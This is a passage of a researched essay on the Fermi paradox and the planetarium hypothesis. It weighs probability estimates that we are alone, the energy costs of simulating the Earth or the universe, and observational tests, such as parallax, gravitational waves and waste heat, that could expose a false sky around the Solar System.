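They then did this with real estimates. Randomly combining published values for each factor gave a 30% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 10% that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the figures rose to 52% and 38%. The average number of civilizations is misleading here, because in that version it is still 27 million in the galaxy.

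These probabilities don't yet take the silence into account. With it included, the probability that we are alone is between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures come from counting only the failure to find anyone around 1,000 nearby stars, and the high ones from also assuming that civilizations would have spread and reached us by now.

The result depends mostly on one factor, the rate at which life originates. Sandberg and colleagues let this rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, a judgement others could dispute. They show that the result doesn't depend much on their other choices. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, there is a 41% chance that the galaxy is empty apart from us. If we found life on Titan, where Centauri Dreams says a separate origin would be clear,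 we could rule out most of the extremely low rates. The silence would then be puzzling again, unless intelligence were the rare step.

### Simplicity and evidence

By Occam's razor, as Webb applied it to the thrown ball, a real sky is a simpler explanation than a simulated one. But simplicity alone doesn't tell us how much the silence ought to move us, and for that we need Bayes' rule. It says that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how strongly each one predicted it:

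P(planetarium | silence) / P(empty | silence) = [P(silence | planetarium) / P(silence | empty)] × [P(planetarium) / P(empty)]

An empty universe is certain to be silent, and so is a planetarium whose builders want us to think we are alone. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, so hearing nothing, even for another thousand years, would not change the odds between a planetarium and an empty universe.

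This is the most favourable case for the planetarium hypothesis, because it defines the fake sky as empty. Builders who can fake a sky could also fill it with friendly civilisations or warning beacons. If we consider all possible fake skies, only some would be silent, so the silence slightly favours an empty universe.

The silence is evidence against a crowded galaxy that we ought to be able to see, so it makes every other hypothesis more likely. How much more likely it makes the planetarium depends on how probable an empty galaxy was to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the planetarium starts with a chance of one in a million and that a crowded galaxy would certainly be visible. If an empty galaxy had only the 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of the invented example, the silence would make a planetarium almost certain. If it had the 52% chance that Sandberg and colleagues arrive at, the planetarium's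 chance would less than double, to about one in 520,000, and an empty galaxy would account for nearly all the remaining probability.

The planetarium hypothesis has appealed only to people who were very sure that the galaxy should be crowded. Anyone who accepts even the 30% chance, from the published estimates, that we are alone in the galaxy can explain the silence without a simulated sky.

Ćirković's more basic complaint is that most of the "solipsist" solutions either cannot be tested at all or can be tested only over very long times and distances, which puts them outside science as people usually understand it. Accepting them also means giving up the working assumption that the world is roughly as we observe it, and he thinks we could solve the paradox by giving up less, for example by accepting that the Earth is unusual. He calls them "a council of despair", but he doesn't think this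 makes them improbable. In his rough ranking by viability, the planetarium hypothesis comes well above the zoo hypothesis and second only to the simulation hypothesis.

Webb is less critical of Baxter on this point because the size limits can be tested, but he and Ćirković disagree less than they seem to. A human culture 100 light years across would test the hypothesis at the kind of distance Ćirković has in mind, and it would rule out only a perfect simulation.

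Passing such a test would count against a planetarium. Evidence for one would be an observation that an empty universe would not produce, such as two measurements of the same star that cannot both be right. There would be no such evidence inside a perfect simulation, so it would have to come from the simulation's boundary or from an imperfect fake.

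## Could a cheaper fake escape detection?

Baxter's size limits apply to builders who copy everything a region could contain. But builders who only want to deceive us can leave out whatever we never examine. Their workload then depends mainly on how closely we look, so the size limits are of very little use for estimating it.

### Detail on demand

Bostrom described in 2001 how such a simulation might work. The simulators would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars and galaxies in highly compressed form, keeping only the properties we can observe from the Earth or from spacecraft. When somebody was about to look through an electron microscope, the computer would fill in something plausible. Our own computers are the main exception, because they depend on microscopic events whose results we can check. The simulators might have to represent these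 computers continuously, down to single logic elements.

Most of the computation would then go into simulating brains. Bostrom cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for one human brain, and roughly 10³² to 10³⁵ operations for all of human history. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit for 2.7 kelvin, 10³⁵ operations would take 2.6 × 10¹² joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about 45 minutes. A perfect copy of the Earth would take 10⁴⁰ times as much energy. Real computers use far more energy than the Landauer minimum, but that difference is small compared with a factor of 10⁴⁰.

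According to *Paragon*, Baxter also considered a simulation that was perfect only while someone was looking at it. He said this would need less processing but would give us "more opportunities to catch them out".

In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains how a simplified simulation could be detected. If a bowl of ice melts while nobody is watching, a simple model can supply the temperature of the water a day later. If a camera records the melting, the model has to be much better, because scientists may study the pictures afterwards. Simplifying a hurricane is even riskier, because it leaves traces on everything around it, and somebody could eventually work out that no real hurricane would have left them. The builders have to guess which details will matter, or invent them later in a way that fits every existing record.

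Nobody has shown how a less detailed simulation could reliably escape detection. In a comment under computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024), a reader signing as Sabine asks how any program could give consistent answers without simulating the entire universe. She suggests that climate scientists could use such a method if someone found one.

Bostrom suggested that the simulators could fix a mistake afterwards by editing the brain of anyone who noticed it, or by going back a few seconds and running the scene again. This works only if we are programs. Builders who put a false sky around real people would have no saved copy to go back to, and they would have to alter photographs and notebooks as well as memories. Baxter mentioned the cruder method of keeping us from looking, by taboo or by controlling the space programme. He concluded that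 we should seek out the places that are hard to probe.

### A false sky around a real Solar System

Suppose that the Solar System is real and that a shell at 200 AU, a little farther out than Voyager 1 is now, hides everything beyond it. Making the shell display a convincing sky would be harder than finding the material to build it. At one kilogram per square metre, the shell would have the mass of about six Jupiters, far less than one star.

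Stars painted on the shell would not escape detection, because each would appear to shift by 0.57 degrees over the year as the Earth goes round the Sun, slightly more than the width of the full Moon. Tycho Brahe, who measured star positions to about a sixtieth of a degree in the sixteenth century, looked for a yearly shift of this kind and found none. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away and shifts by only about 1.5 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

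The spacecraft New Horizons has since provided a much longer baseline for measuring this effect, which astronomers call parallax. In April 2020 it was about 47 AU from the Earth. According to *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons* (2025), Proxima Centauri then appeared about 32 arcseconds from its position as seen from the Earth. For Wolf 359, which is 7.9 light years away, the difference was about 16 arcseconds. Real stars at those distances should show these shifts, whereas stars painted on a surface 200 AU away would have shifted by more than ten degrees.

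New Horizons was well inside Baxter's 100 AU limit, so the builders could not have faked its pictures at the boundary, as they might have faked Voyager 1's readings. Instead, they would have had to show Earth and the spacecraft different skies at the same time.

The builders could make every patch of the shell send the right light in every direction, as a hologram does. The sky would then look right wherever we put our telescopes. They could instead track each telescope and aim a separate picture at it, which takes less equipment but responds slowly. Light takes about 28 hours to travel 200 AU, so the builders would learn a day late that a telescope had moved, and their corrected picture would take another day to arrive. In the meantime, a spacecraft that changed course at random would record the stars slightly out of place.

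The shell would also have to fire particles at us. Vazza mentions a single cosmic ray particle, recorded in 1991, with an energy of 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, or 48 joules. That is tens of millions of times the energy that the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator on Earth, gives to a proton.

Neutrinos and gravitational waves pass through matter almost unhindered, so the shell could not keep out the real ones, and the false sky would have to agree with them. In August 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and telescopes then found a fading light in the same part of the sky. If the waves came from outside, the builders had to supply matching light on time. Faking the waves would be harder. By the standard formula, builders working from 200 AU away would have to whirl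 an object with the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres around at a tenth of the speed of light to match the strength of the first waves detected, in 2015.

The easiest false sky to build may therefore be the real one with the aliens edited out. If the shell let most things through, the builders wouldn't have to simulate parallax, cosmic rays or neutron stars. They would have to invent only what we see in place of other civilizations. Nearly everything astronomers have learned would then be true, but those civilizations would be hidden from them.

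Solid objects also have to get in and out of the shell. Astronomers have identified at least three visitors from interstellar space: 1I/ʻOumuamua in 2017, 2I/Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. 3I/ATLAS approached at about 58 kilometres per second, or 12 AU a year, so it would have come through the shell in about 2009 and would reach the far side in the early 2040s. Unless the builders opened the shell for it, they had to launch a convincing fake comet 16 years before anyone here noticed it. Some of the solar system's own comets also cross the shell. Hale–Bopp, which was bright in 1997, travels out to more than 300 AU. The builders would have to let it out, or remove it and send back a copy some 2,000 years later.

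A spherical, uniform shell would exert no net gravitational pull on comets inside it, though people sometimes object that it would. A narrow cone drawn from a comet in any direction meets a patch of the shell, and the opposite cone meets another. If one patch is three times as far away as the other, it has nine times the area, but each kilogram of it pulls with a ninth of the force. The two pulls cancel, and so do those of every other pair. Newton proved this in the seventeenth century.

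The proof doesn't rule out a comet hitting the shell. If one side had a thick section or heavy machinery, the shell's gravity would no longer cancel out inside it, and orbits there would be disturbed. Because the Sun and a uniform shell exert no net force on each other, the builders would have to steer the shell to keep it centred on the Sun.

### Vazza's three simulations

A fully computed world avoids these engineering problems, but it still needs a computer. Besides the perfect copy of the Earth, Vazza considered simulating the whole visible universe and simulating the Earth in less detail. He used the Bekenstein bound to estimate the information required and assumed a computer at 2.7 kelvin.

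| Simulation | Finest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to write it once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.55 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The first case would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe. The third is meant to cover builders who save energy by simulating less detail. To find out how coarse a simulated Earth could be, Vazza looked for the finest detail that experiments have already probed throughout the planet. The more energy a particle has, the shorter its wavelength and the finer the detail it probes. Cosmic rays have the highest energies, but they test only the atmosphere, and earthquake waves show the deep interior only to within about 100 km. Energetic neutrinos pass through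 the whole Earth. The most energetic one detected so far had about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres.

Storing a world at that level of detail would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Running it is another matter. Vazza assumes that the program must move each neutrino forward by one wavelength at a time, in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. He gives the job to the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a black hole just big enough to hold the data and a few nanometres across. It would need between 1.4 million and 100 million years for each simulated second. (He gives 14 million for the lower figure, a slip in converting seconds to years.)

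The simulation need not run in real time, because people inside it wouldn't notice if it ran slowly. Even so, a computer that started at the Big Bang would have simulated less than three hours by now. Vazza calculates that running in real time would take at least 10⁶⁶ watts, which would use up the mass-energy of the observable universe in about three days.

He also tried time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. Each simulated second would then take between about a minute and three hours. This change makes the simulation over 200 billion times faster, so whether it is feasible depends almost entirely on how much detail the deception needs.

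Vazza's critics dispute this. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that objections like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume a fully comprehensive simulation. Edge and Brown defend the same view at length in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which follows their 2026 commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. They say that simulators have to produce consistent experiences, and that rock nobody examines doesn't need any particles in it.

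Vazza anticipated this and accepts that a hallucination in a single brain would escape his limits. But he argues that many people comparing experiments need a shared world, which soon requires a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without showing it. Results have to agree only where somebody checks them. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, adds that compressed statistical models and reversible computing could reduce the energy needed.

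The critics seem to be right about the neutrinos. A neutrino detector records flashes of light in ice or seawater, so to fake a neutrino, the builders only need to produce flashes with plausible energies, directions and rates. They don't have to follow the neutrino through thousands of kilometres of rock in steps a hundred-millionth the width of a proton. Vazza allows this kind of shortcut for the sky, where he lets the builders give astronomers fake data using "a modest amount of extra computing resources", and it is hard to see why it wouldn't also work for neutrino detectors.

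Still, Vazza's critics have not shown that a shortcut would work. They give no method for keeping all the invented results consistent, the problem Chalmers raised. In a Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) answered Edge and Brown with "I stand by my take" and said that he had tested the versions that physics can test. That reply is fair, but those versions do not include the kind of planetarium that sensible builders would make.

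### Builders with different physics

All these calculations assume that we know the conditions under which the builders work, but some of the numbers come from the sky they would be faking. We get the temperature of 2.7 kelvin from the microwave background and the mass of the Milky Way from the motions of its stars. If the real universe outside were a thousand times colder, erasing each bit would take a thousandth of the energy, even with the same laws of physics.

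Baxter's own example was Boltzmann's constant, which helps set the Landauer limit. According to *Paragon*, he said builders who had faked it "could be capable of a lot more".

To find out how different the builders' universe would have to be, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with the same laws as ours but different constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Each constant could vary over 40 orders of magnitude. He picked out the universes in which someone could run the less detailed Earth in real time on the equivalent of one gigawatt. Many combinations worked, but they required constants that differed from ours by orders of magnitude. He didn't check whether any of these universes could contain planets or life. If the builders' universe has different laws, he thinks we can say nothing at all about it, just as conscious creatures inside the video game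 *Pac-Man* would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never guess that gravity exists.

Allowing the builders any physics we choose removes every size limit, and those limits made the hypothesis testable. The builders could then fake a region of 100 light years or a billion, so no expedition could produce evidence against the hypothesis.

Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* (2017), makes a similar complaint about simulation claims in general. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had argued that a simulation on a grid could not reproduce the symmetries of relativity, and that this almost ruled out the simulation hypothesis. Aaronson agreed that the hypothesis explains nothing, but advised people to "blame it for being unfalsifiable rather than for being falsified". If the Bekenstein bound holds, about 10¹²² quantum bits would describe the whole observable universe,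 and a large enough computer outside it could handle that many. In his 2024 post he added that even discovering physics that no computer could reproduce wouldn't settle the question, because the universe outside might have such physics too.

Bostrom replies that we could at least get evidence *for* a simulation, for example if the simulators made a window pop up in front of us with an announcement. The builders of a planetarium could also reveal themselves, but if we have to wait for that, we have nothing to investigate. Baxter's original proposal is better because it assumes known physics and a perfect copy, and so rules something out. Aaronson's criticism applies to Baxter's proposal once its defenders give up either assumption.

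### Looking for the leak

Baxter ended his talk with ways to look for "a leak in reality", many of them jokes. He suggested that the far side of the Moon looks different because the builders had to replace a painted Moon with real rock in a hurry in 1969, that solar eclipses may be a programmer's signature, and that everybody could reproduce cold fusion for a few weeks until the builders fixed the bug. He also pointed out that the biggest dust storm ever seen on Mars coincided with the arrival of the Mariner 9 probe. In each case he picked out an oddity after the event, and anyone who searches that way will always find some.

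He also listed the inconsistencies between general relativity and quantum mechanics. This is closer to a real test, but the conflict is between two theories and has not yet led to contradictory experimental results. Even a real contradiction between measurements would be weak evidence. In the 2010s and 2020s astronomers kept getting two different values for the expansion rate of the universe, about 9% apart, and they sensibly looked for errors or new physics. A discrepancy would point to a planetarium only if it had a pattern that only a false sky would produce. For example, spacecraft in different parts of the Solar System might measure different distances to the same star, or the stars might appear to shift for two days after each random change of course. Baxter's advice to look for strain at the boundary is useful because it suggests where such patterns would be clearest.

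Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed a different test in 2014. If a computer simulated space as a cubic grid of points, the most energetic cosmic rays would favour certain directions. Vazza reports that the highest energies seen so far already limit the spacing between points to at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and notes that physicists already know how to remove this kind of error from their own simulations. A negative result would therefore exclude only one way of writing the program.

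Bostrom would prefer that nobody run a decisive test. He cites the philosopher Preston Greene's argument that simulators might shut down a simulation once its inhabitants found out they were simulated, because it would no longer show how an unsimulated civilization develops. Baxter wanted to crash the planetarium even though its builders would have a similar reason to end it, since we would no longer think we were alone.

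His last serious suggestion was to look for the builders' heat, because there must be "a big heat engine somewhere". A shell at 200 AU that absorbed all the Sun's light would warm to about 28 kelvin, and its inner surface would glow at that temperature. The sky we see is at 2.7 kelvin, so we can rule out a simple dark shell at that distance. The builders would have to let the sunlight out or refrigerate the inner surface. Even an ideal refrigerator would use about twenty times the Sun's power, but the heat would leave from the outer surface, where we couldn't see it.

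Searching other galaxies for waste heat doesn't solve this problem, because astronomers inside a planetarium would be observing a simulated sky, and the builders would have left the heat out. A galaxy that did glow with waste heat would be evidence against Baxter's hypothesis, because his builders would have hidden it.
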